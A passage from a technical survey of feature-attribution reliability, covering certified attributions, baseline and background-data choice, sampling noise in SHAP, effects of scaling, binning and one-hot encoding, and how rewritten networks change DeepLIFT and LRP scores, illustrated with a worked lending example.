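The factor $\xi_{\max}$ is the top singular value of the attribution's gradient, which is the most that gradient can stretch a small change to the input. None of more than 10 million attacked images exceeded Wang and Kong's bounds. The bounds assume that the attribution changes linearly near the input, an assumption that fails near a kink. For example, every second derivative of the max function is zero at (1.00, 0.99), so the formula predicts no change in the attribution, even though the gradient flips once the second input exceeds the first. Wang and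 Kong avoid this problem by replacing ReLU with softplus, so their bounds apply to the smoothed network.

The bound is also looser when the limit on changes to the input applies to each pixel separately, as in the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues. The simplest version of the bound then grows by a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. This factor is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Wang and Kong derive a tighter bound for this case.

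Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give guarantees for individual pixels and for any attribution method. They first reduce a map to two classes, the top K% of pixels and the rest. Then they add random noise to the image many times and record how often each pixel lands in each class. If one class wins in more than a share $\tau$ of the trials, the pixel receives a certificate that, with high confidence, the winner stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

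$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A threshold of 90% gives a radius of 1.28σ. Pixels without a clear winner get no certificate. Across 12 methods and five networks, LRP and RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image, offered the best balance of certified pixels, localisation and faithfulness.

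Adding more noise increases the certified radius but makes the model perform worse on the noisy copies. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the random noise of 8 units that Ghorbani and colleagues used has a total length of about 12. Covering it at a threshold of 90% would require smoothing noise with a standard deviation above 9, which would completely obscure the image. These certificates therefore protect against much smaller changes than those in the early experiments. They also cover only whether a pixel stays in the top group of the smoothed map, not its exact score or the original map.

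Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, object to a related family of certificates because the guarantees apply to a smoothed classifier and become stronger only as that classifier becomes less accurate. Their alternative works on the original model. It keeps only the features that an explanation marks as important, adds a few others at random, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. About 185 trials are enough to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. In one example, a network recognised a sea turtle from the patches that LIME had selected, but adding three more patches changed the prediction to a coral reef. The method is a useful check on whether the selected features are enough to support the prediction, but it doesn't show whether LIME would select the same patches in a slightly different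 photograph of the turtle.

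## The reference data an attribution is measured against

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both measure a difference from a reference, so changing the reference can change an attribution even when the input, the model and the prediction stay the same. The reference is the baseline for Integrated Gradients and the average prediction over the background data for SHAP. The lender's applicant, aged 30 and earning 40,000, got −0.6 for age and −0.2 for income because past applicants were 45 years old and earned 50,000 on average.

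Suppose the lender now takes its background data from a year with many young applicants, whose average age was 32 and whose average income was still 50,000. The average score falls from 4.8 to 4.28, and the attributions become

age: 0.04 × (30 − 32) = −0.08

income: 0.00002 × (40,000 − 50,000) = −0.2

The applicant's score is still 4.0, but income is now the larger factor. An applicant who was first told that their score was low mainly because of their age would now be told that it was because of their income. Both explanations are correct. Age accounts for most of the gap in score between this applicant and an average applicant aged 45, but little of the gap with an average applicant aged 32.

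### Choosing a baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's gradients by its distance from the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however steep the gradients are. With the usual black baseline, dark pixels get almost no attribution, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out. This could matter for an X-ray, where a collapsed lung appears as a dark area. A white baseline would have the same problem with bright areas.

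Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They also cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which replacing a zero baseline with an average one changed the sign of most features' attributions.

Tables of personal data have no obvious equivalent of a blurred image. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that they rarely offer a neutral reference point. An income of zero, for example, means that the person earns nothing, not that their income is unknown, and most lenders would care a great deal about that.

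One solution is to average the attributions from many baselines. Expected Gradients, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes, does this for Integrated Gradients, usually with baselines drawn from the data. SHAP's common shortcut does the same for Shapley values. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines this version as the average of the attributions from single baselines drawn at random. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one odd baseline, but the result still depends on the population the baselines come from.

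How much the choice of reference data matters depends on how different the candidate populations are. *RelShap* (2026) finds a negligible difference between using reference data from the training set and from the full data set, as long as the two have similar distributions. But an analyst may have good reasons to choose a quite different population. For example, a refused applicant probably wants to know what separates them from the people who got a loan. If those people are 50 years old and earn 60,000 on average, the attributions are −0.8 for age and −0.4 for income. Someone can also choose reference data in order to mislead.

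### What it means for a feature to be absent

SHAP users must also choose how to fill in features whose values the method treats as unknown. Lundberg and Lee's original definition, called the conditional version, uses only cases that share the known values. The common shortcut, called the marginal or interventional version, ignores correlations between features. The two versions can disagree whenever features are correlated.

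Take a simpler lender whose model gives 1 point to homeowners and 0 to everyone else. The data also record home insurance, which the model ignores. Half of the applicants own a home, every owner has insurance, and nobody else does. For an applicant who owns an insured home, the expected scores are:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ownership only | 1 | 1 |
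| Insurance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to ownership** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Attribution to insurance** | **0** | **0.25** |

The difference comes from the third row. In the conditional version, having insurance implies owning a home, so the expected score rises to 1. Insurance then gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. *DynSHAP* (2026) describes the marginal version as what the model would predict if someone intervened on a feature, and the conditional version as what it would predict for a realistic case with that feature's value.

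Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal version is the right one. This contradicts the theory behind the SHAP software, which treats the marginal calculation as an approximation to the conditional one. They therefore consider attempts to improve the approximation a mistake.

The opposing view is that a feature can matter indirectly, so it is good for it to get credit for information it carries about other features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this view and finds serious problems with both the conditional and marginal versions of Shapley values. The conditional version requires an additional model of how the features are related, and the marginal version runs the original model on unrealistic inputs.

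Both marginal and conditional attributions could mislead an auditor looking for discrimination. If the marginal attribution for age is zero in every case, the model may still use something closely related to age, such as years in employment. The conditional attribution for age can be well away from zero even when the model doesn't use age.

The marginal version is now the more common choice in practice. Recent releases of Tree SHAP use it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Sarpong and Commey also recommend it as the default for tree models, but suggest discussing the conditional version if the correlation between features is meaningful, for example because one column is calculated from another.

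### Running the model on people who don't exist

To calculate the marginal attributions above, SHAP has to run the model on a homeowner without insurance and on an insured person without a home. The data contain no such people, so these inputs are off-distribution. This doesn't distort the attributions in the example, because the model ignores insurance.

A more flexible model might still give 1 point to every real owner and 0 to every real non-owner, but output 3 for an insured person without a home. Nothing in its training data would have corrected this. The marginal expected score with only insurance known is now (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the attributions become −0.25 for ownership and 0.75 for insurance. SHAP would then show home ownership as lowering the applicant's score, although every owner in the data scores higher than every non-owner. The conditional attributions remain 0.25 each, because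 that calculation never uses the impossible applicant.

The strange output is a real property of the model, and an engineer might want to know about it before the lender enters a new market, but it is of no use to the applicant. Sarpong and Commey describe the model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation, and the same objection applies to LIME's greyed-out images. The remedy is to generate realistic substitutes, for example by fitting a normal distribution to the data or training a generative model. But then someone has to check that the substitutes are realistic, which is hard with many features.

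### Which hundred cases?

Even after an analyst has chosen a population and a version of SHAP, the software usually works with a random sample of background cases. The official documentation suggests 100. Suppose the ages of the young applicants in the first example have a standard deviation of 12 years. The average age in a sample of 100 will typically be off by about 1.2 years, which changes the age attribution by about 0.05. That would hardly matter for an attribution of −0.6, but about one sample in twenty would turn an attribution of −0.08 positive. With 1,000 cases this would practically never happen.

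Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured this effect on hospital data. They trained a small neural network on intensive-care admissions to predict which patients would die, then explained its predictions for 13,476 others, using 100 random backgrounds of each size. When the background grew from 100 to 1,000 cases, the variance of the attributions fell by a factor of about 14 for age and about 11 for systolic blood pressure. The ranking of the variables also became steadier, but a score for how consistent its exact order was (1 means identical) rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. The most and least important variables had more stable ranks than those in the middle.

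Newer measurements suggest that 100 cases can be far too few for a single person's explanation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained each prediction five times with the model fixed and a new background of 100 cases each time. The results for one type of neural network were:

| Data set | Cases where the five runs disagreed on the top feature |
|---|---|
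| German Credit (988 loan applicants) | 8% |
| Diabetes (392 patients) | 11% |
| Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers) | 68% |

The last data set has only ten features, so the software could evaluate every possible group of them. The disagreement therefore probably came from the draw of background cases. Increasing the background to 1,600 cases reduced how often two runs chose different top three features from 49% to 19%. High-confidence predictions did not reliably have steadier explanations.

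The attributions changed little between runs, but the rankings changed because many features had nearly equal scores. Someone who sees all the numbers can recognise a near-tie, but someone who receives only the top three reasons can't. In one extreme case, the model gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. The top three reasons in one run were the size of the loan, its duration and the applicant's existing credits, while in another they were savings, the checking account and credit history. For the median applicant in the same data, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

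Replacing the background data with a small number of cluster centres is a popular way to make the background less random, but it also changes the reference. Hwang and colleagues found that it made repeated runs agree much more. However, for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is measured against the intended population.

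A larger background doesn't remove all the noise. German Credit has 16 features, which can form 65,536 groups, and the software evaluated at most 1,024 of them. Even with all the training data as background, roughly 9 to 13% of pairs of runs for the neural networks had different top three features.

### Settings that define what "removed" means

Attribution methods for images have had the same problem for years. In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen varied the settings of several methods on 1,735 photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. LIME's maps changed when the researchers changed only the random seed, and also when they increased the number of altered copies of each photograph from 500 to 1,000.

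Changing the number of patches into which LIME divides an image made one measure of average accuracy vary 130 times as much as changing the random seed did. This comparison probably understates the seed's effect on individual images, since random differences between images largely cancel in an average over the whole collection.

Some attribution methods have settings that determine what counts as removing part of an image. One method slides a grey square across the picture and records how much the score falls. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map, because the network still recognised the ball from the rest. For a ball 19 pixels wide, large squares highlighted an area bigger than the ball. Another method looks for the smallest region whose blurring destroys the prediction, so the amount of blur is in effect its reference. More blur made the maps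 noisier for an ordinary network, but smoother for one trained to resist small changes to the pixels. Users therefore cannot treat any one setting as correct for every image and network.

### Partial dependence curves

Partial dependence is a popular way to show how a model responds to one feature overall. The software sets that feature to the same value $z$ for every case in a data set, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values of $z$:

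$$PD_c(z)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f\bigl(X_i^{c=z}\bigr)$$

Here $X_i^{c=z}$ is the $i$-th case with feature $c$ changed to $z$. The value of the age curve at the applicant's own age is the expected score when only age is known, which is also the first step of a marginal SHAP calculation.

For the lender's linear formula, a different data set moves the age curve up or down but leaves its slope at 0.04. The shape can change if the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a model might add 0.01 to the risk for each year of age in patients with high blood pressure and subtract 0.01 for everyone else. This model's age curve shows average risk rising by 0.002 per year if 60% of the patients in the data have high blood pressure, but falling by 0.002 per year if 40% do.

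In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (2021), Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek took a model that predicted heart attacks and changed only the data used to draw its partial dependence curves. By altering resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate, but not age, they could make the curve for age slope up or down. The average shift in the data was small, at most 0.027 on a measure where 0 means identical distributions. By altering three variables, they could also make the model appear to depend on a patient's sex or hide that it did.

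These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most damaging changes and used small data sets. An ordinary update of the data would rarely have such an effect. The comparison between models is more widely useful. On the heart data, the curves of a linear model hardly moved, while those of a deep decision tree, a neural network and a support vector machine moved the most. A boosted ensemble was also very stable with 10 trees, but not with 320. This fits the blood-pressure example, because one feature's effect can depend more on the others in a complex model.

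### Stating the reference

Sarpong and Commey object to calling all this a failure. They argue that an attribution should change with its baseline, because using a different baseline means asking a different question. They see a problem only when researchers don't say which baseline they used, or present a result that depends on it as the one true answer.

This argument works well for the lender's two explanations, since "−0.6 compared with applicants who are 45 on average" and "−0.08 compared with applicants who are 32 on average" don't contradict each other. It works less well for random noise, which remains after the analyst has named the population, and it doesn't help an applicant whose explanation uses a well-defined but irrelevant reference.

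At a minimum, anyone who publishes an attribution needs to state what it was measured against. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist that includes the exact output being explained, the baseline or background data and the number of cases drawn from it, how absent features are treated, and how features are grouped, for example into age bands. It also covers the number of samples or integration steps, the random seeds, and an estimate of the variation between runs.

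Hwang and colleagues would replace the single run with a summary of several, giving each feature's median score, its range, and how often it reached the top three. For the applicant with the 94% prediction, no feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs. A loan officer who saw this would have had grounds not to quote any of them as the main reason. The slowest computation they reported took about 24 hours for 9,000 cases, or roughly ten seconds each, so five runs for one refused applicant would take less than a minute.

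A list of seeds and sample sizes would be of little use to most applicants. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) want the provider to translate such details into plain statements of what the reader can and cannot conclude. For the lender's original explanation, one such statement might be: "Your score is 0.8 points below the average of our past applicants. Three quarters of that gap is because you are younger than their average age of 45."

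## How the input features are scaled, grouped and encoded

The lender records age in years from birth and income in single units of currency. Whoever chose this format probably wasn't thinking about explanations, and could have recorded the same facts in other coordinates. A reparameterisation of the input rewrites the features and adjusts the model to match, so every case still gets the same prediction.

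If the lender measures income in units of 10,000, its formula becomes 2 + 0.04 × age + 0.2 × income, and the applicant's income is 4. If it instead counts age from 18, the formula becomes 2.72 + 0.04 × (years over 18) + 0.00002 × income, and the applicant's age is 12. The score is 4.0 each time, but some of the attributions change. Each cell gives age first and income second.

| Method | Original features | Income in units of 10,000 | Age counted from 18 |
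|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.04, 0.00002 | 0.04, 0.2 | 0.04, 0.00002 |
| Gradient times input | 1.2, 0.8 | 1.2, 0.8 | 0.48, 0.8 |
| SHAP | −0.6, −0.2 | −0.6, −0.2 | −0.6, −0.2 |

Changing the unit of income reverses the ranking of features by gradient. Moving the zero point of age reverses the ranking by gradient times input. The SHAP ranking stays the same after both changes, as long as the background data go through the same conversion.

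The algebra is short. Replace a feature $x_i$ with $u=cx_i+d$, and call the adjusted model $\tilde f$. Then

$$\frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial u}=\frac1c\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},\qquad u\,\frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial u}=\Bigl(x_i+\frac dc\Bigr)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient depends on the unit $c$. Multiplying by the input cancels the unit, but the result still depends on the shift $d$. Integrated Gradients and SHAP use the difference between a value and its reference, so the shift cancels as well. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* calls this property affine scale invariance and gives the example of temperature, whose attribution should be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that the input, the baseline and the model must all be converted together.

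Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) proved in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that Shapley values stay the same under any smooth one-to-one recoding of a feature, such as a change of units or the common replacement of income with its logarithm. Integrated Gradients attributions can change, because the method follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, and a straight line in income is not a straight line in log income. For a model that multiplies two numbers, with baseline (1, 1) and input (4, 2), Integrated Gradients gives 4.5 to the first number and 2.5 to the second. If the first number is recoded as its logarithm without changing the model's output, the attributions become about 4.84 and 2.16. Shapley values from the same baseline are 4.5 and 2.5 in both cases.

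Recoding can also move the baseline without anyone noticing. Two past applicants who earn 25,000 and 75,000 have an average income of 50,000. Averaging the logarithms of their incomes and converting back gives about 43,300, so the "average applicant" has a different income in each version.

Many modellers standardise their data, subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. When the lender's data are standardised, zero stands for the average applicant, so gradient times input gives −0.6 for age and −0.2 for income, the same as SHAP. Both scores were positive before standardisation.

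### A shift that the network cancels out

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, studied this kind of shift in neural networks. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, which made black −1 and white 0.

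The second network needed no training. A unit in the first layer computes $w^\top x+b$, where $w$ holds its weights and $b$ is a constant called the bias. If every image shifts by $m$, subtracting $w^\top m$ from the bias cancels the shift exactly:

$$w^\top(x+m)+(b-w^\top m)=w^\top x+b$$

Everything after the first layer is therefore identical, including the predictions, and both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a reliable method should give both networks the same saliency map, a requirement they named input invariance. Implementation invariance applies only to networks that receive the same input values, so Integrated Gradients can satisfy that axiom and still fail this test.

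Plain gradients passed the test, as expected from the algebra. Guided backpropagation and PatternNet, which look for the input patterns that activate a network's units, also passed. For methods that divide the output score among the inputs, the results depended on the reference point. The last column of the table gives the results of a second test, in which the shift was a checkered pattern.

| Method | Reference point | 1 subtracted from every pixel | Checkered pattern added |
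|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Zero, by implication | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients | All zeros | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients | Lowest pixel value in the data | Unchanged | Changed |
| LRP | Zero, by implication | Changed | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Estimated from the data | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The failures are easiest to explain with gradient times input, which gives no attribution to a pixel whose value is 0. In the first encoding the black background has the value 0, so all the attribution goes to the white strokes of the digit. In the second encoding the white strokes have the value 0, so all the attribution goes to the background.

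Using the lowest pixel value as the baseline solves this, because that value is black in both encodings. It stops working with the checkered pattern, where no single number stands for black everywhere in the image. Adding the pattern to the baseline as well would have left Integrated Gradients unchanged. PatternAttribution, a relative of LRP, passed both tests because it takes its reference from how pixels vary together across the data, which a constant shift doesn't affect. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

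Kindermans and colleagues also calculated a shift that would make gradient times input display a drawing of a cat as the explanation for one digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Every method in the table except PatternAttribution then showed a cat. A person would notice a cat, but the researchers point out that attributions for sound or text are harder to inspect.

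This is partly the baseline problem again. The model worked correctly, and according to the paper, normalising the data to undo the shift would have fixed many of the methods. The case also shows that a baseline given only as a number, such as zero, is not fully specified. An image's pixels can be stored from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, so a reader needs to know which image the zeros represent.

### Binning

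Binning replaces a number with the range it falls in. Nobody can recover an age of 30 from "25 to 59", so binning is not a reparameterisation. The model needs a number as input, and software often uses the middle of the range, which here is 42. With the background mean still at 45, the SHAP attribution for age changes from −0.6 to 0.04 × (42 − 45) = −0.12. The attribution for income stays at −0.2, so income becomes the main factor.

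Binning also raises the applicant's score from 4.0 to 4.48. If the lender refuses everyone below 4.5, the applicant is refused either way and cannot tell that the score changed.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured such effects in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using two sets of US census data from Virginia. The first had 46,144 people and eight features, used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The second had 25,524 people and 16 features, used to predict whether a person had public health insurance. The researchers built boosted-tree models with XGBoost and divided age into bins of equal width or bins holding equal numbers of people.

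For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. Grouping age into 12 bins, without changing the model, reduced the value to 0.37 and moved age to fifth place. The researchers' intuition is that an age of 30 stands out among older people, while a range like "under 50" is ordinary.

In the income data, grouping age into five or ten bins moved it by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking. When age had been the top feature, it often fell three to five places. Coarser bins generally made age look less important, and some age groups were affected much more than others.

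The ranking behind the figure of 20 places must have counted every category of every feature separately, because a data set with eight features has only eight places. The researchers also trained a new model for each way of binning in these tests, so some of the movement may reflect a real difference between models.

A second set of experiments was meant to avoid this by keeping the model fixed, although the paper's formal description of the method has the model trained on the binned data. The researchers showed that someone can also choose the bins to hide a feature, by searching for the boundaries that pushed age furthest down the ranking. They measured each explanation's fidelity, defined as the share of people for whom the SHAP values still added up to the originally predicted outcome. Fidelity was 88.6% on the income data and 94.4% on the insurance data with two age bins, and 94.6% and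 97.4% with seven.

This check is lenient because it only tests whether the total falls on the right side of the cutoff. The lender's binned explanation would pass even though the age score has shrunk by four fifths.

Patel (2026) ran a cleaner test in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. He trained one random forest, a collection of 200 decision trees, to predict income from older census data, and then kept it fixed. He grouped ages into three, five or ten bins, replaced each age with the middle of its bin, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time. He also reran each explainer on unchanged data to measure how much its scores varied by chance.

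In all six versions, Kernel SHAP's score for age moved by 2.4 to 59 times this chance variation. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Depending on the bins, 45% to 94% of people kept their predicted class, but their age score changed by more than almost any change a rerun produced.

The changes were small in practice, though. The typical change was largest with three bins of equal width, at about two percentage points of predicted probability. With ten bins it was about a tenth of a point. The top three features stayed the same for the typical person in every version. A reader would have seen the same shortlist of reasons but a somewhat different number for how much age counted.

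This is much smaller than the shift of 20 places, which was an extreme case across retrained models. Patel kept one model, ranked 12 whole features and reported typical changes. Patel's results are therefore the better guide to how binning alone affects an explanation, though they come from one feature in one data set and don't show that binning is generally harmless.

LIME's score for age changed by more than chance only with three bins. LIME may look stable only because its scores varied more from run to run and because a straight line fitted across several bins tends to average out the steps between them. By default, LIME's software for tables bins every numerical feature into quarters. Patel had to switch this off to get an unbinned version for comparison, and many people who use LIME are probably reading binned explanations without knowing it.

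### Categories split into columns

Most models can't take a word such as "north" as an input. The usual solution, one-hot encoding, gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the rest. SHAP treats each column as a separate feature. As Hwang and colleagues note, a non-smoker may get one score for "smoker = no" being 1 and another for "smoker = yes" being 0, even though both values represent the same fact.

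Adding up the columns' scores does not in general give the right score for the category. For example, a lender might award one extra point to homeowners in the north and compare a northern homeowner with a southern applicant who owns no home. If region is a single feature, both ownership and region must change to earn the point, so each gets 0.5.

Now suppose that region is encoded as two columns, "north" and "south", and that the model checks both, as a decision tree easily might. It awards the point only if the applicant owns a home, "north" is 1 and "south" is 0. All three columns have to change, so each gets a third of the point. The two region columns now add up to 0.67 and home ownership has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33, even though every real applicant still gets the same prediction.

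The extra column added a player to the game, which changed the score of a feature that nobody had re-encoded. The calculation also ran the model on people who live in both regions or in neither. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes adding up the columns' scores as a common misconception. Its remedy is the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. Amoukou and colleagues make the same kind of correction to conditional SHAP by revealing all of a category's columns at once, as a single feature. In their simulated example, the sign of the summed score depended on the encoding and was often the opposite of the category's true sign.

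This matters for Hwang and colleagues' findings about race, because they added up the columns. They started with four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other) and tried several ways of merging them. On the insurance data, merging White and Black brought the importance of race close to zero. With only White and "Rest", the average score for race fell slightly on the income data, but race was the top feature for far fewer people. With only Asian and "Rest", race was rarely the top feature, but for those few people its average score was higher than before. Fidelity stayed at 98% or more in every merged version for which they tested it.

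Merging White and Black people into one group discards information, so a model can't use that column to treat them differently. But merging also reduces the number of columns, which alone can change the summed score, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Either way, an auditor who saw a score near zero would learn nothing about differences within the merged group.

### Which cases count as near

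The scale of the features also determines which cases are close. The lender's applicant is 30 and earns 40,000. Suppose one other person is 31 and earns 41,000, and another is 60 and earns 40,000. With income in single units, their distances from the applicant are about 1,000 and 30, so the 60-year-old is closer. With income in units of 10,000, the distances are about 1 and 30, so the 31-year-old is closer. Scale would badly affect a method such as LIME, which gives nearby copies more weight, if its software didn't first divide each feature by its standard deviation.

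Most data has no single correct measure of distance. In *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026) compared two measures on brain data. They represented each person as a matrix of correlations between parts of the brain. The Frobenius distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between matching entries of two matrices. The trace distance adds up the sizes of the differences along the directions that distinguish the matrices. For each measure, the researchers trained a classifier that uses a person's distance from people in the training data. They then suppressed one part of the brain at a time in the data and recorded how much the classifier's score changed.

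Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two lists of important brain regions.

| Data | People | Accuracy, Frobenius | Accuracy, trace | Agreement of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural MRI, Alzheimer's disease | 215 | 0.825 | 0.826 | 0.78 |
| Functional MRI, autism | 871 | 0.709 | 0.718 | 0.66 |
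| EEG, Alzheimer's disease | 65 | 0.698 | 0.688 | 0.84 |

The rankings agreed less about which parts distinguished patients from healthy people, and their correlation was only 0.47 for structural MRI. So a researcher looking for signs of Alzheimer's disease could report noticeably different brain regions depending on a choice that hardly affects accuracy.

However, the two classifiers were trained separately and didn't always give the same person the same label. In a related analysis, their labels matched for 95% of people in the structural MRI data and 87% in the functional MRI data. The study is therefore weaker evidence about explanations than the lender's change of units, which leaves every prediction the same. It does show that the choice of distance is worth reporting.

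### Has the question changed?

The defence of baselines carries over to representations: a new one asks a new question, so a new answer is no error. For binning, Patel proved a version of this. If $q$ is the function that replaces an age with its bin value and $B$ is the background data, then Kernel SHAP satisfies

$$\phi(f\circ q,\;x,\;B)=\phi(f,\;q(x),\;q(B))$$

The left side explains the model with a binning step added before it. The right side explains the original model for a person whose actual age equals the bin value, against a background of people with binned ages. On this reading, −0.12 is the correct age score for an applicant aged 42.

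Whether that reply resolves the problem depends on what the lender's model received when it made the decision. If the lender bins ages before scoring anyone, the applicant's real score was 4.48, so −0.12 is the right explanation and −0.6 is wrong. But if the model received an age of 30, the binned explanation accounts for a score the applicant never got. In that case the reply only restates the problem, because the applicant asked about their own score.

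Completeness can be used to check the binned attributions. They add up to −0.32, but the difference between the applicant's real score and the average is −0.8. Anyone who knows the real score and the average can see that something is missing.

The check doesn't work for categories, because the scores in the homeowner example add up to 1 with either encoding. The reply is even weaker here, because the person, the prediction and the comparison are all the same. The only new question is how much each column contributed, which only someone working with the software would think to ask.

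The reply is partly right about units. A gradient of 0.2 per 10,000 of income is equivalent to one of 0.00002 per unit of income, and both are correct. The error comes from ranking either one against a rate per year of age. For gradient times input, counting age from 18 does change the question, because the comparison is then with age 18 instead of age zero, but the user may not know that the method makes a comparison at all.

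### What a reader could ask for

A reader could reasonably ask for an explanation that uses the original, unencoded features, with age in years, region as one feature, and the person's actual values. This is not hard to do. In their later study of repeated SHAP runs, Hwang and colleagues treated the encoding as part of the model, so that SHAP changed the original features and the software then encoded each altered case. In the homeowner example, this gives 0.5 to ownership and 0.5 to region, and never creates a person who lives in two regions. Patel did the same with his census data, whose 12 features would otherwise have become 106 columns, with 15 separate scores for occupation alone.

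If the model works with bins or merged groups, this approach handles them correctly because they remain part of the model that made the decision. The explanation should then describe the bins. An applicant might want to object to "your age group, 25 to 59", which is a different reason from "your age, 30". An auditor would need both the original and the encoded data, since the encoded data no longer show which groups were merged.

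Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers the grouping of features and the display of scores. For the display, they ask researchers to state whether they took absolute values, rescaled the scores or cut off the small ones.

A lender still has to decide how finely to divide the facts. It could treat income as one feature or split it into salary and bonus. With its linear formula, the scores for the two parts would add up to −0.2. In a model where features interact, however, splitting income could lower the score for age, just as the extra region column lowered the score for home ownership. The applicant can fairly ask the lender to choose one grouping that people would recognise and to use it for everyone.

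## The same predictions from a rewritten network

An engineer can rewrite a network so that it makes the same predictions as before, without changing its inputs. The effect on an explanation depends on what the rewrite preserves. When two networks give the same output for every input, gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give them the same attributions, but LRP and DeepLIFT may not. When the probabilities match but the logits differ, the attributions from any method that explains a logit can change. Scores for a network's internal parts can change even when every attribution to an input feature stays the same. These cases are easy to confuse because each pairs identical predictions with a different explanation, but they need different remedies.

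### Two programs for one function

Suppose taxable income is income minus an allowance of 1 minus deductions, with a minimum of zero. One programmer subtracts everything and then replaces a negative result with zero. Another takes the allowance off income first, replaces a negative result with zero, subtracts the deductions, and again replaces a negative result with zero. Written as neural networks, with $x_1$ for income and $x_2$ for deductions, the two programs are a pair that Sundararajan and colleagues used as a counterexample:

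$$f=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad g=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when income is below 1, and both outputs are then zero, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. With an income of 3 and deductions of 1, each outputs 1. These are the attributions, with income first and a baseline of (0, 0) for the methods that need one:

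| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Shapley values | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, ignoring constants | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, with a share for constants | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

Along the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows, the output stays at zero for the first half and then rises with a gradient of (1, −1). The average gradient is (0.5, −0.5), and multiplying it by the distances of 3 and 1 gives 1.5 and −0.5. The calculation does not use the order of the steps inside the network. Shapley values depend only on the outputs at four points, which are the same for both networks.

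DeepLIFT works backward through the steps. In $f$, the two inputs together raise the inner sum by 2, from −1 to 1, but the output rises by only 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves both credits, from 3 to 1.5 for income and from −1 to −0.5 for deductions. In $g$, the allowance is subtracted from income alone, so income's credit falls from 3 to 2 and the credit for deductions stays at −1. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which does not generally hold for the finite differences that DeepLIFT and LRP use. The chain rule ensures that a calculation has the same gradient however it is divided into steps.

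The last row of the table shows how much the scores can depend on a convention. LRP's basic rule ignores constants such as the allowance. If the allowance gets its own share of the relevance, it receives −1 in both networks and the disagreement disappears, but the scores for income and deductions no longer add up to the output.

Guided backpropagation fails in another way, because it discards negative signals at every ReLU unit. It gives deductions a score of zero in both networks, even though the output falls as deductions rise. Replacing $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ with $x_2+\text{ReLU}(-x_2)$, which always has the same value, changes that score to −1.

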